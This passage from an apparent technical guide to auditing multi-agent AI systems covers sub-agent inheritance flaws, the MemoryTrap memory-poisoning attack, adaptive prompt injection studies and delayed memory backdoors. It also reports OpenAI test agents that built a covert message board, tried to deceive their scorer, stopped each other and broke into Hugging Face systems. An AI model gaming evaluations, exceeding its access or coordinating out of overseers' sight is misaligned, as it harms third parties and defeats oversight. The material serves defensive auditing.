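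Their own model assumes a single copy, made at time t₀ when the sub-agent starts. If somebody finds an injection in the parent's memory and deletes it at a later time t₁, the sub-agent still has the old version and may continue to act on it. The same applies if the user withdraws an instruction after t₀. An owner who cleans up the main agent therefore also has to find every sub-agent that started before the clean-up.

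The demonstration for this weakness tests something slightly different. The main agent read a shared file containing the word "SAFE" and recorded in a second file that it had verified this. A sub-agent then changed the first file to "COMPROMISED", but the record of the verification did not change. The same thing could happen with two ordinary programs if one changed a file after the other had checked it. It is still a problem for a group of agents, because another agent that reads only the record will rely on a check that no longer holds.

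OpenClaw also gives sub-agents all tools by default except four for managing sessions. Cai and colleagues started a sub-agent with a prompt unrelated to running programs. They then got it to run a program disguised as a music file and to register the program to start at every login. The program ran again after a restart, without needing an agent. The researchers had enabled the command-line tool themselves, so the configuration was not quite standard. The sub-agent had no tool that its parent lacked, so the pooled list of permissions stayed the same. But the owner no longer had any separation between the sub-agent and its parent, and an attacker could target one more agent with command-line access.

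In the last demonstration, one sub-agent reported the price of Bitcoin every half hour and another updated it every ten seconds. When somebody asked the first to stop the second, it did. Under the rules of Cai and colleagues, only the main agent, which had started both, should have been able to do that. So the set of running agents is also shared state that a sub-agent can change. This limits Spera's result that a safe group remains safe when an agent leaves, because the result doesn't account for agents whose job is to check or block what the others do. If another agent shuts down one of these checkers, the group may become more dangerous.

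Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from five further vendors:

- MiniMax M2.5
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick
- Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus
- DeepSeek-V3.2
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex

All five reproduced the core behaviour, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the fault is in the framework and that changing the model doesn't meaningfully help. Their conclusion is convincing for inheritance, because OpenClaw copies the memory whichever model it uses. It is less convincing for the Bitcoin agents, because the model had to comply in stopping the other agent, and a more cautious model might have refused. The paper describes one demonstration of each weakness and gives no success rates, so we can't tell from it how the models differ.

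Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, have only task-oriented sub-agents. These inherit less, and one can't stop another the way one Bitcoin agent stopped the other. Outdated information remains a problem in both frameworks, and neither formally limits a sub-agent's tools to what its role requires, although Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the frameworks' advantage to missing features rather than deliberate protection. If so, an update that adds those features could also add the weaknesses.

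### A memory that outlasts the session

Hostile text saved in an agent's long-term memory can affect later sessions. In 2026, Cisco described MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code's memory. In the version Cisco examined, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's own instructions.

The attack began with a routine request to set up a software project. Claude Code offered to install the packages it needed, and the user agreed. The installation ran a malicious script that overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects. The script also added a hook whose output reached the model before every prompt, and changed the user's start-up file so that Claude Code would turn its memory back on if the user had turned it off.

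As a first test, Cisco planted an instruction to begin every answer with a particular phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. Cisco then planted bad security advice. When the user asked where to store a secret key for an outside service, the agent recommended a source file that would become part of the project's shared history and gave no warning.

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview with the Cisco researcher Idan Habler, introduces the case by saying that a single poisoned memory object can spread across sessions, users and sub-agents. Cisco's own account shows only that the false advice persisted across one user's projects and sessions, and after restarts. Habler says in the interview that poisoned memory might reach a different user's conversation or a sub-agent. That is a reasonable warning for systems where several users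 or agents share a memory, but he doesn't report an experiment. The popcorn test in OpenClaw is better evidence of spread to sub-agents, though it concerns another product.

Habler also describes "trust laundering", in which untrusted text mixes with trusted text and becomes input for other agents. An agent that reads another's memory takes in any hostile text the other has picked up, perhaps several tasks earlier. The mail agent's summary in the refund example dropped the source of a claim in much the same way. With memory, the agent that could have identified a claim's source may no longer be running.

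Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. Cisco says this greatly reduces the problem, because memory files no longer have the same authority. Anthropic also told Cisco that it considers the user of a machine fully trusted, so scripts running under the user's account may change settings and memories. It said users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

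This position is defensible for a single user, since a malicious script running under the user's account could do plenty of harm without any agent. It is harder to apply to a group of agents, because an agent that can run commands outside a sandbox typically runs them under the user's account. By the same reasoning, it would be entitled to change the settings of every other agent on the machine. An owner who wants the agents to have different permissions can't trust them all as much as the user.

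### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing created their own shared state and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's report.

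OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program by using one particular flaw. It started tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared a service for installing software, where they could leave text for others to read. On 8 July, an agent that was stuck on its task left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

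By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

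This happened without an outside attacker planting an instruction. The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones that no model had solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a general way to deceive the scoring program and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's data.

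The agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version did no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out by cheating. An agent that arrived ten hours after the first message found this mistaken belief presented as fact on the board, along with the notes of the agent that had started the board, and then organised hundreds of others based on it.

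Some of the messages fit the definition of inter-agent prompt injection, since no agent had the right to give another agent orders. But METR found that the recipients recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. Blocking all hostile text from outside would not have prevented this.

Agents had also made boards before the July one. In May, during training, an agent used the same kind of service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and other agents found the note and added their own. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing software allowed this. In late June a security alert led staff to another improvised board, but they decided to let the test continue. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, but the agents had a new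 board two days later.

OpenAI thinks training made this more likely. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some learned to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Erasing the board could remove the messages, but the models would still tend to look for a place to leave new ones. An inventory of everything the agents could write to would have included the software service, even though nobody intended it for conversation.

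### What the board contributed

Agents gained new access through the board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Any agent that read the message could then use them, although OpenAI hadn't changed any agent's settings. A posted credential, like the billing password in the team's notes, is formally data but has the same effect as a change of settings.

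Methods spread in the same way. The next morning, the same agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and another agent reproduced the result and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents also shared files, including programs that other agents could run. METR identified 5,161 shared files from the period it studied.

The agent that had taken over the first agent's notes also sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random, and nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. Some recipients passed parts of their assignments on to other agents.

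The clearest group gain came from experiments that a lone agent couldn't have carried out. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and been shut down. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they shut down, and agents still running could read it. The agents that arranged this risked failing their own tasks and could not benefit from the results themselves.

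Any agent could post under any name, so the board had no reliable record of who wrote each message. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. At least 19 agents then published keys that let others verify their messages, and METR counted 429 signed messages. One agent still seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

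How much the coordination helped remains unclear. METR judges that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone, but it had no comparable agents without a board to test this. OpenAI found that agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board, so agents with access to it probably also had more time. Coordination sometimes failed badly. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked everyone to leave a shared file alone, then found that somebody had changed it anyway. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to deceive the scorer.

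At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an external process ended them but doesn't know which one. The attack weakened considerably at that point, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, so it's hard to tell from the outcome how far the group could have gone.

METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that it noted any omission important to its conclusions. A more serious limitation is that METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. The model made mistakes that the investigators noticed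 only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. METR warns that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. The message count comes from the stored files, so it is more reliable than the account of what the agents achieved together.

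## Recomputing the group's reach with the channels included

An auditor with a list of channels can recompute the closure, this time recording which agent holds each permission instead of pooling the permissions. The auditor also represents each channel as a rule, so that what one agent writes can become something another agent knows or acts on.

An invented support desk shows the difference. The company runs four agents:

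| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | tickets from outside | copy tickets into the shared notes |
| Records | customer data; the notes | write to the notes |
| Builder | the notes | edit files in the code repository |
| Mailer | the notes; a list of approved addresses | mail notes to addresses on the list |

The list of approved addresses is a file in the repository, and at first it contains only addresses inside the company. The owner forbids one effect, customer data leaving the company. The pooled fixed list passes the check because this effect requires permission to send mail outside the company, and no agent has that permission.

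### Which agents can influence which

The auditor can begin by asking only who can influence whom. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V can read. If W(U) is the set of places U can write to and R(V) the set V can read from, the condition is

W(U) ∩ R(V) ≠ ∅.

Parisel calls this a meeting. Two agents that can message each other directly also meet. Parisel counts their meeting in both directions even if one agent only gives orders, because the agent taking orders may return a result or a file that contains an injection.

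The support desk has six of twelve possible arrows. Three run from Triage to the other agents through the notes, two run from Records to Builder and Mailer, also through the notes, and one runs from Builder to Mailer through the address list. Triage can therefore reach every other agent. Parisel defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach. Triage can only copy tickets on its own, but its effective autonomy also includes reading customer data, editing the repository and sending mail.

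Parisel calls the method a conservative screen, because a path of arrows doesn't establish that any agent would obey another or that data would travel the whole way. Two successive arrows may depend on unrelated files. The model also leaves out time, the state of a task and conditional approvals. A positive result therefore means only that somebody should look at the configuration. Parisel leaves it to future work to measure how often such results are right.

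The screen doesn't quite detect the problem at the support desk. Effective autonomy includes only actions that agents already have, and none of them has "send mail outside". Parisel's model allows the owner to declare customer data and outgoing mal to be domains that must stay separate, which could produce a warning. But Records can write to notes that Mailer reads, regardless of what the address list contains, so the warning would remain even after the owner had secured the list.

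The screen can also miss routes, because Parisel doesn't keep every arrow. Each arrow gets a score based on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation. The distance between two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, while two in Finance are at most 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, apart. For a meeting through a shared resource, the score is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The arrow stays only if its score reaches a threshold θ that the owner chooses. With θ at 0.21875, one of the five meetings in the example drops out because everything involved belongs to the same part of Finance.

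Suppose one agent writes only Finance files, a second reads those and writes only Engineering files, and a third reads only Engineering files. Each handover stays within one department, so the method removes both arrows for their low scores, although an instruction could pass from the first agent to the third. Parisel also limits how far apart a single agent's actions may be, but the middle agent stays below the limit of 0.5 used in the example. Parisel concedes that low scores between pairs don't rule out longer paths, but the method searches for those paths only after removing the low-scoring arrows. An auditor can avoid this by setting θ to zero, which keeps every arrow, and using the scores only to decide what to examine first.

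### The rules in the order they fire

Arrows can't express that Mailer needs both customer data and an outside address. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, reject ordinary graphs for this reason and use rules with joint preconditions, as Spera does. They also allow a step to change the system, so that the steps after it follow different rules. The address list requires exactly this, since an edit to it changes where Mailer may send. Four rules describe the support desk:

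| Rule | Preconditions | Agent that acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | an outsider sends a ticket | Triage | the outsider's text is in the notes |
| r2 | the outsider's text is in the notes | Records | customer data is in the notes |
| r3 | the outsider's text is in the notes | Builder | an outside address is on the list |
| r4 | customer data is in the notes; an outside address is on the list | Mailer | customer data leaves the company (forbidden) |

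Rule r1 fires first. Then r2 and r3 fire, in either order, because both need only the outsider's text. Both of r4's preconditions are now met, so it fires and adds the forbidden effect to the closure.

In r2 and r3, the outsider uses the permissions of Records and Builder. Rule r3 also gives Mailer permission to write to an outside address, although nobody has changed Mailer's own settings. In r4, Mailer combines what Records and Builder have supplied. Mailer doesn't have to be tricked, since mailing notes to listed addresses is its job.

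Removing any one of the four rules blocks the route, because no step has an alternative. Triage has to copy tickets, Records has to write to the notes, and Mailer has to send them, but Builder can work on the code without editing the address list. The owner can therefore remove r3 by moving the list to a place where no agent can write. The new closure contains the outsider's text and the customer data in the notes, and nothing further follows from them.

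After a cut, the auditor has to look for other ways to the same result. If the repository also contained Mailer's own code, Builder could remove the address check and reopen the route. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes a session with a coding agent in which removing the command line would have prevented only one class of effect, reading secrets from the environment, because the agent had a second tool for each of the others. The tool list at the start of the session covered only 30% of the tool surface. An agent can also schedule an action for later, so it may look harmless while idle. These findings come from a single session, and the agent itself classified its tools from their descriptions.

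### The smallest group that can cause an effect

A minimal sufficient coalition is a group that can bring about an effect but cannot if any member leaves. It resembles Spera's minimal unsafe set, with agents in place of permissions. The support desk's only such coalition for the forbidden effect contains all four agents. The fourteen smaller groups (four single agents, six pairs and four trios) are all safe, so an auditor who tested every pair and trio would find no unsafe group.

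This result assumes that Records and Builder misbehave only when an outsider's text tells them to, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without an outside attacker. If the auditor deletes the outsider's text from the preconditions of r2 and r3, Records, Builder and Mailer can cause the leak without Triage. Moving the address list works in both cases, but cleaning up the tickets helps only if the agents need the outsider's text to misbehave.

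In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) identified such coalitions for three real coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They compiled 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and examined each under 13 configurations. The participants were the main agent, its sub-agents, the human user and, in some configurations, a model that reviews requests. The table shows the smallest number of participants that each outcome required in seven of the configurations.

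| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant | Two participants | Three participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
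| Gemini CLI, Plan mode | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

The mode names are a poor guide to these numbers. Full access lets Codex do only two more things than before, but 279 outcomes no longer need a second participant. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing but leaves it the command line, so the agent can still do everything it could in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which makes most outcomes impossible.

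Chen and colleagues also distinguish between an added agent that becomes a participant whose contribution the others need and one that becomes a substitute that can act without them. The model reviewer in Gemini CLI is a participant. In OpenCode, even the sub-agent meant for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes alone. An owner who adds agents to check each other may only be increasing the number of agents that can each do the damage.

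The figures show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. The researchers supplied the reviewers' decisions, so the experiment shows whose approval an outcome requires but not how easily an agent could get it. If the researchers missed a route, more outcomes may be possible than they counted, or fewer participants may be enough to reach one. They also ask what participants can do, regardless of who prompts them. Applied to the support desk, their method would identify the coalition of three that excludes Triage.

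Wu and colleagues count "trust domains" instead of agents. A domain contains everything that one party administers, updates or could compromise together. If a payment needs two of three approvers, but one office can reset all their passwords, the three approvers count as one domain. In their worked example, a device signs documents. Normally, the domain that issues commands and the domain that controls the device must act together to produce a signature, but whoever can replace the device's software can produce one alone. There are therefore two minimal coalitions, one with two members and one with a single member, and an analysis of the normal procedure would find only the first.

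They applied the method to a protocol from their own company, Havenlon. The ordinary route required five domains, but replacing a certificate reduced the number to three. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its cases are calculations, not tests of running systems. Its list of coalitions is complete only if the analyst has included every route, including updates and recovery procedures. For the support desk, the method also takes into account who administers the agents, which the list of agents doesn't show. If one employee administers all four, that employee alone can cause the leak.

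### How long an attacker would have to wait

The closure treats r2 and r3 as certain once their preconditions hold, but a model may ignore the text. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker puts hostile text in every ticket, and that on any one ticket Records complies with probability 20%, Builder complies with probability 10%, and Mailer sends the note with probability 90%.

If all three have to act on the same ticket, because the company clears the notes and restores the list each time, the chance of success per ticket is

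0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

The attacker then has to send 1/0.018, or about 56, tickets on average.

The wait is much shorter if the address list stays as Builder left it. Builder complies for the first time after an average of ten tickets. On that ticket, Records and Mailer also do their part with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the attack succeeds at once. Otherwise, with probability 0.82, the attacker has to wait for a later ticket, which takes another 1/0.18 tickets on average. The mean wait is therefore

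10 + 0.82/0.18 ≈ 14.6,

or about 15 tickets. Within the first thirty tickets, the attack succeeds with a probability of 92%, compared with 42% if the company resets everything each time. If the customer data stays in the notes as well, and Mailer keeps sending them, the mean wait falls to about 12. Builder's reluctance accounts for most of what remains.

These calculations assume that the agents decide independently of each other and that their responses to one ticket are independent of their responses to the next. The first assumption is doubtful for agents that run on the same model, since the same texts may persuade all of them. In the extreme case, Records and Mailer act every time Builder does. The attack's chance of success per ticket is then 10%, more than five times the 1.8% that multiplication gives, and the mean wait is ten tickets even if the company resets everything. Dependence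 can also lower the chance of success. If the wordings that persuade Builder never persuade Records, the attack can't succeed on a single ticket, but it can still succeed over two tickets if the changed list persists.

The second assumption is just as doubtful. A rate of 10% may mean that Builder follows any given text one time in ten, or that one text in ten works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who keeps sending the same ticket will either succeed quickly or never succeed, while one who changes the wording will still need about ten attempts to find a text that works. An owner who knows only the average rate can't tell which case applies.

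### Deciding which routes to examine first

Parisel's method compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions for n agents with up to m actions each. For fifty agents with forty actions each, that is 3.92 million comparisons, which a computer finishes quickly. People need much longer to review the results. If the support desk added an orchestrator that exchanged messages with all four agents, the map would connect all twenty ordered pairs of agents, directly or through the orchestrator, and the owner would learn little from it.

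The auditor can reduce the number by keeping only routes that start with text an outsider can write and end in a forbidden effect. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does something similar automatically. The software reads a program's source code and maps its agents, prompts, tools and shared memory. It can't predict whether a model will hand a task to another agent, so it includes every handover the code allows. It then looks for routes by which untrusted input can reach a powerful tool. In 5,399 agent programs, it found 238 such risks, so at most 4.4% of the programs contained one. A map that deliberately includes too much can therefore still produce a list short enough for people to check. However, the software covers only programs built with one of five agent frameworks, not finished products such as Claude Code. The list may also be short because the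 software missed some routes.

Steps at which software checks an authorisation can also be removed, provided agents can't forge the authorisation. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates three relations for this purpose: who can send messages to whom, who can authorise an action, and who can request it from the tool. In its model, a request is guarded if the tool checks proof of authorisation before acting. The support desk doesn't separate two of these relations. Builder has no right to decide who may receive mail, but Mailer treats any address in the file as approved, so Builder's edit has the effect of an authorisation.

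To rank the remaining routes, the auditor can consider how much harm each would do, how many of its steps require a model to obey hostile text, and whether the result of a step persists. The size of the coalition is a less reliable guide, because a larger coalition can succeed sooner. A route through two agents that works on one ticket in a hundred takes a hundred tickets on average, while the route through all four agents takes about fifteen if the changed list persists. Parisel's distances can help order routes that are otherwise similar, since no single team is likely to notice a route that crosses departments. A step that several routes share deserves early attention, because blocking it may remove them all.

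## Testing whether a route works in the running system

The rules for the support desk predict that a stranger's ticket can lead to customer data leaving the company. Two of those rules depend on a model obeying hostile text, and the 20% and 10% rates in the calculation were invented. To learn the real rates, the auditor has to attack the system and count how often a model obeys.

### Building a copy

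The auditor needs a copy of the system in which a successful attack harms nobody. The copy has the same four agents, with the same models, standing instructions, tools and memory settings. It also needs the address list, the shared notes and any program that can start an agent. Its customer database contains only invented people, and its mail server stores every message instead of delivering it.

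This copy needs stronger isolation than the live system, because the auditor is trying to make the agents misbehave. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test in which OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The copy should have no internet connection and no working credentials, and any web pages or software the agents need should come from a prepared store.

### Three conditions

Suppose the auditor wants to know what the address list contributes, since Builder can edit it and Mailer relies on it. The same attack then runs under three conditions:

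1. Each agent works alone. It receives the hostile ticket directly, with prepared text in place of anything the other agents would have written.
2. The whole group works, but Mailer reads a fixed copy of the address list that Builder can't edit.
3. The whole group works with the channel open.

If an agent working alone can cause the leak, the leak isn't a group gain. But comparing lone agents with the full group doesn't isolate the channel, because the group also has more models, more attempts and other channels. The group with the channel cut has all of these too. What the channel adds is therefore

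p(open) − p(cut),

where p is the share of trials that end in a leak.

Suppose each condition has 100 trials, and data leaks in none of the trials with lone agents, 3 with the channel cut and 21 with it open. Opening the channel raises the leak rate by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 27. Under the rules on the list, there should be no leaks with the channel cut, so the data in those three trials must have left by a route the auditor missed.

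The cut has to leave the rest of the system working. If the auditor deleted the address list instead of fixing its contents, Mailer couldn't send anything, and the leak would stop along with the agent's ordinary work.

### What to record

Wang and Zhang, of MIT and the University of Chicago, find where an attempt fails by following a unique marker through four stages: an agent sees it, stores it, passes it on and acts on it. A count of leaks doesn't show where the other attempts failed. In 950 runs with five models, every model was fully exposed to the marker, and the models differed only at the later stages.

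At the support desk, the auditor would record whether the ticket reached the notes, whether customer data followed it, whether Builder added the outside address, and whether Mailer sent anything to that address. If Builder adds the address in ten of a hundred trials but Records never supplies any data, the test finds no leaks, even though only Records' caution prevented them in those ten trials.

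*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates writing a memory, retrieving it and using it. An agent may store a hostile memory and never retrieve it, or retrieve one that has lost its harmful part. Agents also often summarise what they save, so an auditor who searches for a random marker could miss an instruction that survived in other words. A better marker is something the attack needs, such as the outside address.

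Third, the auditor should record whether the group still does its normal work, since a support desk that refuses every ticket leaks nothing. For this reason, *TAMAS*, a collection of tests for groups of agents, includes 100 harmless tasks alongside its 300 attacks. The auditor should compare how well the group does its normal work with the channel open and with it cut. If cutting the channel makes half the ordinary tickets fail, leaks may have dropped partly because the agents did less.

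### How many trials are enough

Often an attack never succeeds during the test. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For larger n, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a success | Highest rate still compatible |
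|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even after 75 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 4%, which is high for a company that receives thousands of tickets a month. Bounding the rate near 1% takes about 300 trials.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a route doesn't work. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt meant to extract secrets from a main agent with several sub-agents failed in all five trials. When the researchers repeated the prompt up to 15 times in each trial, it succeeded in three of five. A 6% chance of success per attempt would explain both results, since five single attempts would all fail 73% of the time and 15 attempts would succeed at least once 60% of the time. Repetition may also make a model more likely to comply, as the paper suggests, but five trials are too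 few to separate the two explanations.

Comparing two conditions takes more trials than most people expect. Three leaks in 100 trials with the channel open and none in 100 with it cut may well be due to chance. If the channel made no difference, all three leaks would still occur with the channel open about 12% of the time. For five leaks, all with the channel open, the figure is about 3%.

This arithmetic applies only to the kind of attack tested. Three hundred trials with one ticket give a good estimate of how often that ticket works, but almost no information about how often a differently worded ticket would. Varying the ticket helps, as long as the variations resemble what an attacker would try.

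### Attackers who learn from failure

A real attacker will keep changing the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks in this way against 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

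Two of the defences rely on how developers arrange the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against these defences as rarely as 1% of the time. The researchers then had a language model propose variations, kept the ones that scored best and varied those again. This raised the success rate above 95% against both defences. One text that worked against prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a requirement for completing the user's, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

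Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built an attacker from a group of agents that work in teams, post notes on a shared whiteboard and can see the best attack texts other teams have found. Its injections succeeded against even the most robust models tested, and all of the models became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

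This test favours the attacker in some ways. Google DeepMind had switched off the protections that normally surround its Gemini models. The attacking agents also received a score after each attempt, with partial credit for making the target call the right tool with the wrong details. A stranger who attacks a support desk by sending tickets normally gets no such score, and sending many tickets may attract attention. However, the test covers only the model's next step after it reads the hostile text, so it doesn't measure whether an attack would get through several agents.

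An auditor can save money by starting with simple attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a three-stage test that starts with existing attack texts, moves on to versions that look less like instructions, and ends with ten rounds in which a language model adapts the text to the defence being tested. One defence, a program that cleans up text before the agent reads it, failed noticeably only in the last stage, so an auditor who stopped after the second stage would have recommended it.

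Adaptation also changes what counts as a trial. If an attacker makes 300 attempts, each building on the last, and all of them fail, the result is one failed search, not 300 failed trials. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts against nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary software, which checked the model's answers before the user received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. Because these attempts weren't independent, they don't show that the true leak rate is at most about 0.02%, as the same number of independent attempts would. They are still strong evidence that the filter resists that attacker, but weaker evidence that it resists one that searches differently.

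In the three-condition test, the attacker should get the same number of attempts in each condition and adapt to each separately. Otherwise the auditor might develop a text with the channel open and simply reuse it after the channel is cut. Cutting the channel would then look more effective than it is, because nobody had looked for a text that works without the channel.

### Four defences on a six-agent system

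*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, by Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy, is one of the few studies to measure defences on a whole group. It tests six agents that analyse financial documents. An orchestrator directs the other five, which fetch documents, run code, analyse, check compliance and write the output. Paul and Nandy prepared 50 hostile texts for each of 14 attack routes and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each route, they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

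They then added four defences. Agents signed their messages and attached a record of who had contributed to them. A filter checked the text entering or leaving each agent. Each agent's role determined which tools it could use, and a monitor checked for unusual patterns of communication.

| Where the attack enters | Routes | Only instructions to resist | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
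| Results from tools | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as stated | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

The fall from 31.2% to 4.2% is large, but the rows above the 4.2% figure average 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes. Some of the rates also can't come from 50 trials per route. For example, four routes would have 200 trials, where nine successes would be 4.5% and ten would be 5%, so 4.6% is impossible. Either the defended system had a different number of trials or the table contains errors.

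More importantly, Paul and Nandy tailored the attack texts to the undefended system but not to the four defences. When a text failed in an early round, they revised it to help it get past the instructions in the agents' prompts. They then tested the defences with the resulting fixed set. The filter builds on the work in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, where a similar defence failed noticeably only against adapted attacks. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better.

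Reporting the highest of three models' rates also inflates the result. If each model followed the instructions in 30% of texts as its true rate, and each were tested independently on 50 texts, the highest measured rate would average about 35%.

Signing messages alone reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy explain this by saying that injected instructions can't forge a signature. The result is surprising, though, because an agent misled by an injection can still put a valid signature on its own message. Perhaps the attached record of contributors stopped these attacks, but the study doesn't test the record and the signature separately. It also doesn't report how many normal tasks the group still completed, only that the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text.

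*Beyond Single-Model Injection* is a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, and nobody has reported repeating the experiment. It supports the modest claim that these defences together stop most of a fixed set of attacks on models from 2024, but it doesn't establish a 4.2% risk for a system in use today.

### Attacks that take effect later

A test can also be too short when agents keep memories. One study examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on such agents, from four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026). One of the two researchers, an assistant professor at the University of Regina, describes the work in an article carried by Stuff, a South African outlet.

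Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass a check of each individual step because the agent behaved normally until late in the sequence. In the researcher's example, someone slips a note into an employee's notebook saying that requests from a certain person already have approval. Nothing happens until that person makes a request. The risk didn't always rise steadily, as some agents behaved suspiciously, then more normally, before the attack took full effect. A tester who stopped during the quiet period would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

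The researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the number 2,614 doesn't indicate how common such attacks are. Neither account gives the share of attacks that a step-by-step check would miss, or the typical delay. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) provides further evidence of the mechanism. It finds that checks made when a record is written admit records that look harmless but become harmful later, either when a trigger appears or when the agent retrieves several of them together. The second case is a joint precondition inside a memory, since each record is safe without the others.

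How long a test must run depends on how long the system can wait between storing something and using it. If the triggering event occurs in one session out of twenty on average, a test needs about 59 sessions to have a 95% chance of including it. If a rule applies only at the end of the month, the test must reach the end of a month, though the auditor can move the clock forward on the test copy of the system.

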